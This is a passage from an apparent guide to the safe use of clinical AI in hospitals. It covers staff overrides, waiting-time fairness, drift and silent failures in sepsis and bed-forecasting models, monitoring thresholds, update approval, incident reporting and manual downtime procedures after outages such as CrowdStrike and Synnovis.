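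A safety lead can look for this pressure in the override records. Suppose doctors reject 40 of 200 suggested discharges on quiet days but only 10 of 200 on days the hospital is full. Patients are unlikely to be healthier when the hospital is full, so the doctors have probably lowered their standard. The safety lead should then compare how many of the patients discharged on each kind of day came back within a week.

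### Whether some patients wait longer

A placement tool can make some patients wait longer even if it doesn't use race, age or disability as an input. Very few beds suit patients who need a single room, oxygen and a specialist ward. If the tool chooses a patient for each bed that comes free, someone with simpler needs will often fit that bed better, and the hard-to-place patient will keep waiting.

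One remedy is to give patients credit for waiting. Without some rule like this, the infectious patient from the earlier example might never come first. Suppose she would score 15 in Bed C and a surgical patient would score 3. If the tool subtracts one point for every hour each has waited, she comes first once she has waited more than 12 hours longer than the surgical patient. If the hospital considers 12 hours far too long, it can subtract two points an hour, which reduces the difference to 6 hours.

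To find out whether a group waits longer, a hospital has to compare patients who need the same type of bed. The table shows invented figures for people admitted from care homes, who may need isolation more often because they carry resistant germs.

| | From care homes | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Share who need a single room | 40% | 20% |
| Average wait for a single room | 11 hours | 10 hours |
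| Average wait for a bed in a bay | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| Average wait overall | 7.4 hours | 6.0 hours |

Care-home residents wait 7.4 hours on average, compared with 6.0 hours for everyone else. If they had waited as long as everyone else for each type of bed, their average would have been 7.0 hours, so one hour of the gap comes from their greater need for single rooms. The other 0.4 hours comes from longer waits for the same type of bed. A penalty for patients likely to stay a long time could cause that, and the hospital should check the weights.

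The first hour isn't automatically fair either. The hospital decides how many single rooms to keep for infectious patients, and a shortage mainly affects those patients. A woman may also wait while a bed in a men's bay is empty. There are good reasons to separate the sexes, but the hospital still has to plan enough beds for both.

An analyst can also hide unfairness by adjusting for the tool's own priority score. If the tool scores care-home residents lower than they deserve, a comparison of patients with equal scores will find equal waits. The comparison should instead use the needs that a doctor recorded before the tool produced any output. It also has to include patients who were still waiting when the period ended, or who left or died before getting a bed, since they may have waited longest.

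Johnson and colleagues reported that patients in the Bradford research supported the command centre but worried that individual needs might get lost to "the system". Comparing waiting times can't fully address that worry, because averages can look fair while one patient waits 30 hours. Someone should therefore also read the records of the longest waits each month.

### Nurses who could not override a system

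Some nurses say they can't reject what the software produces, though the discussion so far has assumed that staff can. In a survey by National Nurses United, 40% of nurses at hospitals with automated predictions, including predictions of discharge needs, said they could not modify the scores to reflect their own judgment (Advisory Board, 2024). National Nurses United is a US union that has campaigned against the way hospitals use AI.

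A nurse who can't change a score may still be able to reject the action that follows from it. One reason to keep the original score is that the hospital needs it to measure how often the tool is wrong. The nurse needs a place to record her disagreement, and a rule that the discharge or transfer stops until someone has dealt with her objection.

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) gives a more detailed account. It was written for the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre openly critical of AI companies. The report opens with Susan, a fictional nurse based on several nurses' experiences, who can't find anyone able to override the software that sets her shifts. Wells and Park argue that checking whether a tool meets technical benchmarks isn't enough, because tools also change who holds power at work.

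The report drew on eight focus groups with 16 nurses in six states and a workshop with about 60, all members of National Nurses United, according to El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026). Evidence from such a group can show what kinds of problems occur, but not how often, as Wells and Park acknowledge. The union's critical position may have influenced who took part, although Tech Policy Press' *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* notes that the union doesn't reject AI outright.

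One report describes a system that staff could not override, although it managed rosters rather than beds. HCA Healthcare, a US hospital company, uses scheduling software called Timpani in more than 130 hospitals. A psychiatric nurse in Missouri, whom the report calls Luke, said that nobody at his hospital could change the published schedule. A team in Nashville controlled it, and staff could contact them only through the app. Other nurses described working six shifts in a row and an intensive care shift that was badly short of staff. A month earlier, Twenter (2026) had reported complaints about staffing and ignored preferences at several HCA sites in *HCA nurses raise questions over AI-enabled scheduling tool*.

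HCA replied that nursing leaders at its hospitals can change or override schedules when patients need it, and that nurses get 98% of their shift preferences. It also said that comments from 16 people affiliated with a union were not a reasonable way to measure the tool's effect. That is a fair objection to any claim about how common the problem is. But HCA didn't address Luke's point, because a manager may have the authority to override a schedule even when the nurses on shift don't know that authority exists.

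A bed is usable only if a nurse can look after the patient in it, so placement depends on rosters. In the earlier example, the bed manager could avoid the short-staffed ward because another ward had room. If every ward is short-staffed and nobody on site can change the roster, overriding the bed suggestion only sends the patient to another ward with too few nurses.

Fear can also stop staff from using the authority they have. The market research firm Black Book Research surveyed 202 nurses in August 2026. Only 38% felt safe overriding AI, and 33% said they were less willing to report a near miss, according to TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI*. The sample is small, and the question covered AI in general. Still, a hospital where nurses feel this way will record few overrides, and its managers could easily conclude that the tool is always right.

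A hospital can test its lines of authority with an unannounced drill at night. A safety lead asks the charge nurse to reject a bed suggestion and request a roster change on a training copy of the system, then times how long the nurse takes to reach someone who can approve each one. If the nurse doesn't know whom to call, the hospital has found the problem before it delays a patient's care.

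## Detecting errors after the tool is in use

A night drill can show whether staff know how to reject an output that looks wrong. But in a silent failure, the tool keeps producing plausible but wrong outputs, so staff have no reason to reject any of them. The hospital can find such a fault only by looking at many outputs together.

### How a tool fails while appearing to work

Suppose the laboratory changes the code for its test for lactate, a substance that often rises in the blood during severe sepsis. The sepsis software still looks for the old code, finds nothing, and treats every patient as if nobody had ordered the test. If it fills the gap with a typical value, patients with dangerously high lactate get ordinary risk scores. The software then flags fewer patients, and staff may assume that fewer are seriously ill.

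| Change | What goes wrong | What staff see |
|---|---|---|
| New laboratory code | The tool loses one input and may fill in a normal value | Fewer flags |
| New scanner | Images differ in brightness or contrast from the training images | Higher or lower scores for everyone examined on that machine |
| Stalled data feed | The tool keeps using the last readings it received | Steady scores for patients who are getting worse |
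| Different mix of patients | More patients are of a type the tool scores badly | More false flags or more misses |
| Supplier update | The old threshold no longer suits the scores | A sudden jump or drop in flags |

An update can change a tool so much that its old alert threshold no longer suits it. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model used a regression formula with fixed weights, while the second combines many decision trees and trains on each hospital's own records, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. Reaching a sensitivity of 60% required a threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan and 29, 35 and 37 at the other three.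 Epic had recommended thresholds around 6 for the first version, so a hospital that kept its old setting after the update could have had far more flags than its staff could check.

### Six years without retraining

Accuracy can also decline over years without any single fault. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, studied a model that uses triage, the nurse's first assessment in the emergency department, to predict admission. They trained it on 133,814 visits to a hospital in Perth, Western Australia, in 2016 and 2017, then tested it on every quarter from 2018 to 2023, 455,496 visits in total. They left one copy of the model unchanged and retrained two others at regular intervals on all the data collected so far.

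| Model | Chance of ranking an admitted patient above one sent home | Average daily bed error |
|---|---|---|
| Original, on 2016–17 data | 86.0% | 0.04 |
| Never retrained, 2018–23 | 87.5% | 7.42 |
| Retrained every quarter | 89.2% | 4.48 |
| Retrained every half-year | 89.3% | 4.02 |

(The paper's abstract swaps the last two bed errors.) The unchanged model ranked patients slightly better than it had at the start, so a hospital that tracked only ranking would have seen no problem. But the model's bed error was about 12% of the roughly 62 patients the hospital admitted each day. Performance fell most in early 2022, during Western Australia's first major wave of COVID-19.

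The starting error of 0.04 is too small to be a typical daily error, because even a perfectly calibrated model would be wrong by about four admissions on an average day at a hospital this size. The measure apparently lets days with too many predicted admissions cancel out days with too few, so it measures lasting bias. It is therefore a poor match for the average error of 4.0 in the University College London Hospitals forecasts, which Williams and colleagues compare it with.

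Retraining removed over a third of the error, with no significant difference between the two retraining schedules. Bed error still grew over the six years in both retrained models. One likely reason is that the training data always included every old visit, which reduced the influence of recent changes.

To measure how far the patients had changed, the researchers used the population stability index:

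$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

where $e_i$ is the share of patients in category $i$ in the training data and $a_i$ is the share now. If ambulance arrivals rise from 20% to 30% of patients, the index is 0.05. If they rise to 45%, it is 0.30. Values above 0.25 conventionally count as a large change, and the patient's recorded complaint exceeded that in all but one quarter. The index cannot show whether patients had different complaints or nurses had started recording them differently.

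This model could also hide a stalled data feed. Its most useful input was the time since the patient's last hospital admission, and the researchers set blank entries to three years. That is sensible for a patient with no recent admission, but if the feed of past admissions stopped, every patient would appear to have none, and the bed forecast would fall.

### Sepsis alerts at the start of COVID-19

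The mix of patients can change within days. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from the first Epic model before and after each health system's first case of COVID-19, using a threshold of 6 and at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
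| Before the first case | 10,189 | 894 | 9% |
| Of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week later | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks later | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks later | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks later | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the patients who remained were sicker on average. This can explain the higher share of patients who triggered alerts, but staff still had more alerts to answer during a crisis. Nurses at the University of Michigan reported too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020. The study did not measure how many alerts were correct. Even a correct alert might have been unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their sepsis protocols for bacterial infections.

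One week after the first case, the number of alerts per day, 911, was still within the range of the previous two months, but the share of patients with an alert had begun to rise. A hospital should therefore track both.

### When staff act on the output

Outcomes become a misleading measure of accuracy once staff respond to the alerts. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, 50 were ill, and the tool flagged 40 of them along with 95 who were not. Suppose early antibiotics stop the illness in 15 of those 40 before it meets the definition of sepsis. The records then show 25 correct flags out of 135, so the positive predictive value appears to have fallen from 30% to 19%. They also show only 35 cases, 25 of them flagged, so sensitivity appears to have fallen from 80% to 71%. Retraining on these records could make the model much worse, because 15 patients with early signs of sepsis would be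 labelled as healthy.

Conversely, a false flag can look correct. The 2026 study of Epic's second version counted an infection as suspected when a doctor ordered a culture and antibiotics, and a false flag can prompt both orders. If the patient's organs are failing for some other reason, the records will then show sepsis.

A discharge prediction can look more accurate than it is when staff treat it as a target. If the tool predicts Thursday, staff may book transport for Thursday even if the patient could leave on Wednesday. The patient then goes home on Thursday, and the hospital counts the prediction as accurate, although it led to an unnecessary extra night in hospital.

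Several methods reduce these distortions:

- **Use only scores from before staff acted.** Wong, Currey and colleagues repeated their analysis using only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The second Epic model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 80% to 90% of the time, depending on the health system, compared with 82% to 92% in the main analysis. Alerts may have prompted some of those orders, so the method does not remove the problem completely.
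- **Review charts blind, as in the silent run.** This time the later treatment has to be hidden as well as the score, and clinicians judge whether the patient showed signs of infection when the tool calculated it.
- **Compare patients on either side of the threshold.** With a threshold of 6, patients who score just below and just above it are similar, but only the second group gets a flag. If that group gets antibiotics sooner, the flag is probably the reason. This needs many patients.
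- **Record readiness separately from departure.** A doctor notes when the patient is well enough to leave, before seeing the prediction, and the analyst compares the prediction with that date.

Withholding alerts from randomly chosen patients, as the Ohio trial did, gives the clearest answer about whether they help, but it needs ethical approval.

The hospital also has to keep its counting rules constant, or a change of method will look like drift. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, examined the second version of Epic's sepsis model in 31,951 hospital stays. Its ranking score was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis and 0.62 when they used every score. The time window matters as much. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers the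 first version at two US emergency departments in 2023. About 31% of patients with an alert had sepsis, but the positive predictive value for sepsis within six hours was 7.6%.

### A monitoring schedule

Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, advise that before launching a tool, hospitals set limits and plan what to do when the tool crosses one. They suggest that each tool have one owner who knows the clinical work and another who knows the software, with a separate team to oversee them. Low-risk tools may need only a feedback button and an occasional review.

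The schedule below is for the invented hospital from the silent run, which has 2,000 patients and about 100 cases of sepsis a month, and nine flags a day.

| Check | Limit | Who is told | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data feeds, every hour | No new results for 30 minutes in the daytime, or lactate results at less than half their usual number | IT engineer on call; emergency doctor in charge | Engineer traces the fault; doctor warns wards not to rely on the absence of a flag, and suspends the tool if the fault lasts an hour |
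| Alert volume, every day | Fewer than 3 or more than 17 flags, or an unusual share of patients flagged | Clinical safety lead or deputy | Checks the feeds, patient numbers and software version that morning, then reads ten charts |
| Calibration of the bed forecast, every month | Predicted and actual admissions differ by more than 2 a day on average | Bed manager; analyst | Bed manager allows for the bias; analyst corrects the probabilities or asks for retraining |
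| Sepsis results by patient group, every month | Sensitivity in one group 15 points below the overall figure | Clinical safety lead; medical director | Review missed cases, warn staff, and suspend the tool for that group if the review confirms the problem |

The limits should reflect how much each figure varies by chance. If the daily bed error has a standard deviation of 5, its 30-day average has a standard deviation of about 0.9. An average gap of more than 2 would then occur by chance in about 3% of months. The unchanged Perth model had an average gap of 7.42, which would have been well above a limit of 2.

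Small groups, such as the 10 or so dialysis patients with sepsis each month, need a longer period. The analyst should use the latest six months of data each time, which gives about 60 cases. Limits for data feeds should also vary by hour, since a laboratory that sends 60 results at 10 a.m. may send only two at 4 a.m.

### When the daily count leaves its range

If flags arrive independently at an average of nine a day, the chance of exactly $k$ flags is

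$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-9}\,9^k}{k!}$$

When nothing is wrong, the count has a 0.6% chance of falling below 3 and a 0.5% chance of going above 17, so it will leave the range of 3 to 17 on about 1.2% of days, or four times a year. A narrower range of 4 to 14 would give about 23 false alarms a year, and staff would probably stop investigating them.

Suppose the laboratory changes its lactate code on Monday morning, and the hospital has not yet set up the hourly check. On Wednesday morning the clinical safety lead, Dr Shah, sees that the tool raised only two flags on Tuesday. To judge how likely a fault is, he assumes that faults reduce the average to five flags a day on 1% of days. On those days, the count would fall below three about 12.5% of the time. Over 10,000 days, he would expect about 12 such low counts from faults and 62 from chance, so the probability of a fault is about one in six. It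 is still worth spending ten minutes to check the feeds, and when he does, he finds the changed code.

He was lucky to find the fault so soon, because it would push the daily count out of its range only about one day in eight. A weekly total works better. There would be fewer than 44 flags in about 0.5% of weeks without the fault, and in about 92% of weeks with it. The hourly check would probably have caught the fault on Monday.

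Real counts vary more than the formula allows, because infections come in waves and weekends differ from weekdays. The hospital should test its range on counts from past months and widen it if it produces too many false alarms.

### Deciding whether to release an update

Farhad Abtahi of Karolinska Institutet in Sweden told the Greek news site Newsbeast that most medical AI products are locked after approval and do not learn from new data. Each improvement therefore requires retraining and validation. His group's framework for managing these changes is the AI/ML Evaluation and Governance Infrastructure for Safety (AEGIS). *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026), published in October, separates deciding about a new version from judging whether the current one is still safe.

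They test each new version on a fixed set of patients that nobody uses for training. The rules apply in order, and the limits here are the illustrative ones from their sepsis test:

1. **Reject** the version if its sensitivity is below 65%.
2. Send it for **clinical review** if sensitivity is below 66%, specificity is below 60%, or sensitivity is more than 1.5 points below that of the first approved version.
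3. Give **conditional approval**, with closer monitoring, if 30% to 70% of the inputs have shifted in the latest batch of patients, or if there are concerns about fairness or explanations.
4. Otherwise, **approve** it.

A separate alarm sounds if the version already in use does badly on the latest batch, either in absolute terms or compared with its approved performance. It also sounds if more than 90% of the inputs have shifted.

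The researchers tested the rules on sepsis records from 20,336 patients, retraining the model each round.

| Round | Latest data | Sensitivity | Inputs shifted | Decision on new version | Alarm for current version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Same hospital | 72–75% | 0% | Approve | No |
| 6 | Another hospital | 80.9% | 41% | Conditional approval | No |
| 7 | Clean batch, after training on the other hospital's data | 70.2% | 0% | Clinical review | No |
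| 8 | 100 distorted records | 69.7% | 100% | Approve | Yes |
| 9 | Clean batch | 82.4% | 3% | Approve | No |
| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 42.8% | 100% | Reject | Yes |

In round 10, the model still ranked patients correctly 91% of the time, although its sensitivity had fallen sharply. As in the Perth simulation, monitoring only the ranking would have missed the failure.

The full approval in round 8 is harder to defend because the new version's sensitivity was lower than in round 7. The paper explains that comparing it with the first version would have required clinical review, but the full system defers that comparison in this case. The drift limits also have a gap. If 80% of inputs shifted, the ordered rules would not require conditional approval, and the shift alone would not trigger the alarm. The researchers left this gap deliberately to stop decisions from flipping back and forth,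 but a hospital would be safer sending such a version for review.

Rounds 6 to 10 were designed to trigger particular decisions, so they show that the rules work as written, but not how well they detect real problems. A better test compared real batches from two hospitals. At the 30% limit, AEGIS detected none of the differences in batches of 100 patients, 11% in batches of 200, and all of them in batches of 500. It raised no false alarms in 100 batches of each size from the original hospital, though the true rate could still be up to about 3%. The invented hospital would need about a week to collect a batch of 500 patients.

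AEGIS's drift score measures only changes in the inputs, and it checks each input separately. It would miss a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome, such as a new infection that causes sepsis in patients whose readings used to indicate little risk. Nobody has yet tested AEGIS in live use.

A second test, on software that outlines brain tumours, shows that approval can depend on how large a drop in performance the researchers choose to tolerate. The rules rejected one version because it scored 0.723 for overlap with the correct outline, while the released version had scored 0.742. The rules would have approved it if the tolerance had been slightly larger than 0.019.

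AEGIS is mainly for manufacturers and does not replace regulatory approval, but a hospital can still use its method of testing updates on a fixed set of cases. The hospital can keep local cases that the supplier has never seen, run each proposed update on them, and compare the results with those of the current version before switching. The supply contract should require notice of any change that could affect safety, as Joyce and colleagues recommend.

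### Who may suspend a tool

Someone on every shift should have the authority to suspend the tool without calling a meeting. In the invented hospital, the emergency doctor in charge would be able to suspend the sepsis alert, and the bed manager would be able to suspend bed suggestions. Before either is switched back on, the clinical safety lead should confirm that the cause is fixed, and the medical director should agree to the restart.

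Suspending the tool also deprives patients of any benefit from its correct flags. If a fault affects only one group, the hospital can suspend the tool for that group alone. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, describes a sepsis trial in which researchers would stop using the tool for a group it seemed to harm, return those patients to standard care, and retrain the model on data collected during the pause. Another advantage of those data is that the tool's own alerts would not have affected the outcomes.

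### Tracing past outputs

After suspending the tool, the hospital has to find the patients it may already have affected. Dr Shah would take these steps:

1. Establish when the fault began and ended, in this case from Monday morning to Wednesday morning.
2. List everyone the tool scored in that time, including patients it did not flag. At 2,000 patients a month, about 133 would have arrived in two days, and others were already in hospital.
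3. Recalculate their scores with the correct lactate results, using the same software version and threshold.
4. Have a doctor see at once any inpatient whose corrected score is above the threshold, and call those who have gone home.
5. Check whether any wrongly flagged patients are still having treatment they don't need.

If the corrected scores flag nine more patients, about three of them probably have sepsis. Finding affected patients after a fault in mammogram software might mean rereading every image from one scanner. After a fault in a bed management tool, staff can reassess patients who are still waiting, but they cannot undo earlier delays.

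A hospital can trace an error only if it has kept each patient's inputs, score, software version and threshold. In a March 2026 preprint, Afdideh and colleagues add that logs of update decisions should identify the test data and give the drift results and the reason for the decision. The EU's AI Act requires six months of logs, which may be too little for breast screening, where a missed cancer can take two years to appear.

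### Reporting incidents

Patients and families often notice medical errors first, but they rarely know that software was involved. Staff therefore need an easy way to report its involvement. Duke Health in North Carolina added an AI flag to its ordinary incident form, according to Joyce and colleagues. When someone ticks it, a clinical reviewer, a monitor from the AI governance team and the tool's two owners join the usual investigation. They record the severity, cause and remedy, even if nobody was harmed. A separate register holds complaints that are not safety events, such as a screen that is awkward to use.

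A report on the lactate fault should give the times it began and ended, the number of patients affected, any harm, and what the hospital did. The hospital should send it to the supplier the same day, because other hospitals may have the same problem. In the EU, device law requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents to regulators. The AI Act will give hospitals their own reporting duties for high-risk tools. The safety lead should write the local legal deadlines for reporting next to the contact details for the supplier and the regulator.

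Official reports can still miss drift, a gradual loss of accuracy. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 adverse event reports about AI devices made to the FDA between 2010 and 2023. The review concluded that the reporting system could not capture drift, because drift by itself does not count as an adverse event. A hospital that sees sensitivity fall from 80% to 65% should tell the supplier even if it cannot identify a patient who was harmed.

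## Keeping critical care running without the tool

A hospital that suspends its sepsis alert because of drift still has to find patients with sepsis. It needs a downtime procedure, a rehearsed way of working when a digital system is unavailable. Staff will have to do different things depending on which other systems are down.

### What stops and what replaces it

Sometimes only the AI service stops, for example because the supplier's server fails, and staff can still open patient records. In a wider failure, the records or the network stop too, and the missing AI output becomes a minor problem. A hospital may also suspend a tool while its other systems still work.

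| | AI service stops, records still work | Records or network stop too | Hospital suspends the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | Loses predictions of who will get worse; staff rely on bedside monitors and the chart | Loses charts, drug orders and test results; staff use paper charts, printed drug lists and results by phone | Loses predictions, perhaps for weeks; a doctor rechecks patients the tool recently rated low-risk |
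| Emergency department | Loses sepsis flags; nurses work out an early-warning score for every patient | Loses past records, test orders and the list of who is waiting; staff use a whiteboard and paper forms | Loses sepsis flags; managers add nurses to the rota for the extra checks |
| Screening | Loses the AI reading; a second radiologist reads the images, or they wait | Loses the images; the clinic postpones appointments | Loses the AI reading; the service brings in readers and rereads images the fault may have affected |
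| Bed team | Loses forecasts and suggestions; the bed manager uses the live bed list and past averages | Loses the live bed list; the bed manager uses a printed list and phones the wards | Loses suggestions; the bed manager applies the board's written priority rules |

The bed team can usually manage without its forecast by using past averages, which are less accurate. Losing the live bed list is much worse, because then nobody knows which beds are free.

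Staff may not notice that an AI service has stopped if its last scores stay on the screen. Each score should therefore show the time of the readings it is based on and disappear after a set period, such as an hour for sepsis scores.

### What past outages did to patients

The outages described here were general IT failures, and no AI tool caused any of them. Detailed public accounts of incidents in 2025 or 2026 when only a clinical AI service failed are hard to find, perhaps because a hospital has little reason to publish one if its records system still works. These outages therefore probably did more harm than losing an AI tool alone would.

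On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. That day, the American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike technology outage causing global disruption across industries* (2024) reported that some hospitals had noticed almost no effect, while others were delaying, diverting or cancelling procedures. Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* later reported on researchers who regularly probe hospitals' internet-facing systems. They estimated that at least 759 US hospitals had lost some digital service, and more than a fifth of the failures they observed affected patient-facing services. Their method detects when a server stops responding, but not whether the ward had a working alternative or whether a patient was harmed.

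The 2022 outage at Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital trust, lasted far longer. On 19 July, both of its data centres failed in 40°C heat. Each was the other's backup, but they were less than two miles apart. In its own review, Guy's and St Thomas' (2023) reported that the failure affected 371 systems, including patient records, prescribing and test ordering, and that the main clinical systems took about six weeks to restore. In the first two weeks, the trust carried out 71% of its usual planned surgical admissions and 68% of its usual diagnostic tests. It kept its emergency services open using paper records, but diverted some patients who needed urgent specialist care, such as heart surgery, to hospitals that still had access to their records.

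Staff reported 5,726 incidents between July and September and linked 166 of them to the outage. Reviewers classed 145 of these as no harm, 20 as low harm and one as moderate harm. In that case, surgeons had to cancel a pancreas transplant because staff could not have got blood results quickly enough to monitor the patient afterwards. Investigators found no link between the outage and two deaths that medical examiners had flagged. These findings are reassuring but not conclusive, because staff reported fewer incidents than usual while the systems were down, and the harm review was still open when the trust published its findings.

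A hospital can also lose a vital service when a supplier fails. On 3 June 2024, cybercriminals attacked Synnovis, which processes blood tests for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. By late September, the two worst-affected trusts had postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024). NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident* reports that full recovery took until December.

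The counts of patients harmed kept changing. Local NHS figures from November 2024 listed five cases of moderate harm, 114 of low harm and none of severe harm. Two months later, Digital Health's *Synnovis cyber attack caused two cases of severe patient harm* (2025) reported two severe cases and 11 moderate ones. By June 2025, there were about 170 recorded cases, one of them severe, according to LBC's *Russian gang's cyber attack on blood services harmed 170 patients*. The BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* reported that King's College Hospital had confirmed a patient died unexpectedly during the attack, and that a long wait for a blood result was one of several contributing factors. These figures come from different bodies and are not fully consistent, but they suggest that the first official count was too low.

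An attack like the one on Synnovis could also make a sepsis tool fail silently, as the changed lactate code did. The downtime procedure for a laboratory failure should therefore include an instruction to stop relying on the sepsis alert.

### Ransomware and deaths

The strongest evidence on deaths comes from US insurance records. In *Hacked to Pieces*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) studied ransomware attacks, in which criminals block a hospital's systems and demand payment to restore them. According to an earlier draft by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, the data cover 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021, linked to the claims of patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. As one comparison group, Neprash and colleagues used hospitals attacked at least five weeks later, which should be more like the attacked hospitals than hospitals in general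 are.

The number of patients treated fell by 17% to 24% in the first week of a ransomware attack and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in the hospital when the attack began, in-hospital deaths rose by 34% to 38%, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). These patients give the fairest comparison because attacked hospitals often turn ambulances away, which changes the mix of patients who arrive later. In the draft paper, the increase was largest in the most disruptive attacks and among Black patients.

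The study covers only patients in traditional Medicare, and it can't show which lost system caused the harm. But it is harder to dismiss than a count of incident reports, because it doesn't depend on staff noticing the harm and blaming the outage. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 inpatients when an attack begins, and 30 of them would normally die there. An increase of 36% would mean about 41 deaths. The number could range from about 20 to 41 by chance alone, so the hospital's own figures might not look unusual.

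The evidence from WannaCry, the 2017 ransomware attack that hit many English hospitals, is weaker. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* found that affected hospitals had a standardised mortality index about 7 points higher that year. If 100 on that index means the expected number of deaths, about a week of disruption would have had to more than quadruple that week's deaths to raise the annual figure this much. The affected hospitals probably differed in other ways, such as having older equipment.

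### Preparing for an outage

A hospital should prepare in this order, because the first steps protect patients even if the later ones fail.

1. **Keep alarms, ventilators and emergency admission independent of the tool.** A monitor must sound at the bedside when the network is down, and a doctor must be able to admit an emergency patient without a score or a suggested bed. Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, collected 316 reported harms, including fetal deaths after the failure of remote monitoring, and failures of ward alarms. More than half of the reports came from Reddit posts, so they show what can fail but not how often. Joyce and colleagues recommend a searchable inventory of AI tools, which could also list the systems that each tool needs and the equipment that relies on it.
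2. **Keep using a standard early-warning score.** Nurses should calculate it while the AI tool is working, so that they don't have to learn it during an outage.
3. **Print the bed list every hour and save a copy on a laptop that works offline.** In the earlier example, 40 patients left the hospital in six hours, so an hourly list would miss at most about seven departures and a four-hourly list about 27. The list should show each patient's level of care, oxygen and isolation needs, and who is waiting. Guy's and St Thomas' had stored its plan for the order of restoring systems on one of the disks that failed.
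4. **Set a time limit for switching to manual work.** The limit might be 15 minutes for the bed list and an hour for the sepsis alert. It should apply even if engineers expect to fix the fault soon, because early estimates can be badly wrong. Guy's and St Thomas' at first expected to be back in days.
5. **Name the person who declares the switch.** This should be someone on the rota, with a deputy, and their phone numbers should be on paper. The hospital should also tell doctors on the first day that it will support reasonable decisions made with incomplete information. Guy's and St Thomas' sent that assurance 17 days into its outage, and its review recommended a procedure for referring such decisions to someone more senior.
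6. **Rehearse on a night shift.** A supervisor keeps the live screen while the staff on duty work from the printed list for an hour. The supervisor steps in if a patient is at risk, and afterwards counts the differences between the paper and the screen.

Rehearsal matters more now that few staff have worked on paper. Only about 6% of acute NHS trusts still rely on paper records, according to the Royal College of Physicians. During the outage at Guy's and St Thomas', many clinical staff had never used paper processes, forms ran short, and a new group of junior doctors arrived halfway through. The BBC's *Guy's and St Thomas' systems hit by 'ludicrous' heatwave* reported that the trust's chief operating officer told staff that moving to a paper hospital was far from straightforward.

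For the second step, British hospitals use the National Early Warning Score (NEWS2), which gives points for readings outside the normal range. The woman with sepsis might score as follows.

| Reading | Value | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Breaths a minute | 24 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 94% | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | None | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 95 | 2 |
| Pulse | 115 | 2 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 |
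| Temperature | 38.6°C | 1 |
| **Total** | | **8** |

A patient who scores 5 or 6 needs an urgent review, and one who scores 7 or more needs an emergency assessment and would see a doctor at once. A nurse can work out the score with basic equipment and a printed card. It isn't specific to sepsis, so it will also pick out people with heart failure or bleeding, but they need a doctor too.

### Spare readers for a screening service

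A breast screening service that has replaced most second readings with AI needs a way to restore them if the software stops. Suppose it screens 1,000 women a week. If two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, that is 2,000 readings, while the arrangement in the MASAI trial needs about 1,100. Without the software, radiologists would have to do 900 more readings a week, which would take 15 hours at one minute each.

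The service doesn't need the extra 15 hours on the first day. If it promises results within two weeks and normally takes one, it can have one radiologist read every image and then hold the results for a week. If the software is working again by then, it can score the waiting images, and most won't need a second reading. After a week, the service has to find the extra hours or invite fewer women. It should not send out results based on one reading as if nothing had changed.

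When the tool is unavailable, a screening service can call on the radiologists whom AI has freed for other work, provided they still read enough mammograms to stay in practice, since skills may fade with routine AI use. It can also make an agreement with a nearby service, which should use different software or none. If both used the same software, a fault at the supplier could leave them both short of readers at once.

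### Four hours with a full intensive care unit

In a hypothetical case, the network fails at 18:00, and staff lose access to the records and the bed management tool. All 20 intensive care beds are full, and two patients are waiting for one. One is the woman with sepsis, who is in the emergency department and needs drugs to support her blood pressure. The other is a man on a ventilator in the recovery room after emergency bowel surgery.

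The nurse in charge of intensive care holds the unit's bed list, and the bed manager holds the list for the whole hospital. Only they may write on the lists. They phone each other about every change and read it back.

| Time | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | Screens stop updating; nurses check that the monitors and ventilators at all 20 beds are working | Nurse in charge |
| 18:15 | The time limit passes and the hospital switches to paper | Bed manager |
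| 18:25 | A walk round the unit with the 17:30 list finds one error: the patient in bed 7, listed as ready for a ward, is back on high-flow oxygen | Nurse in charge |
| 18:40 | The patient in bed 12, judged fit for a ward that morning, is still fit | Senior intensive care doctor; ward doctor and ward charge nurse agree by phone |
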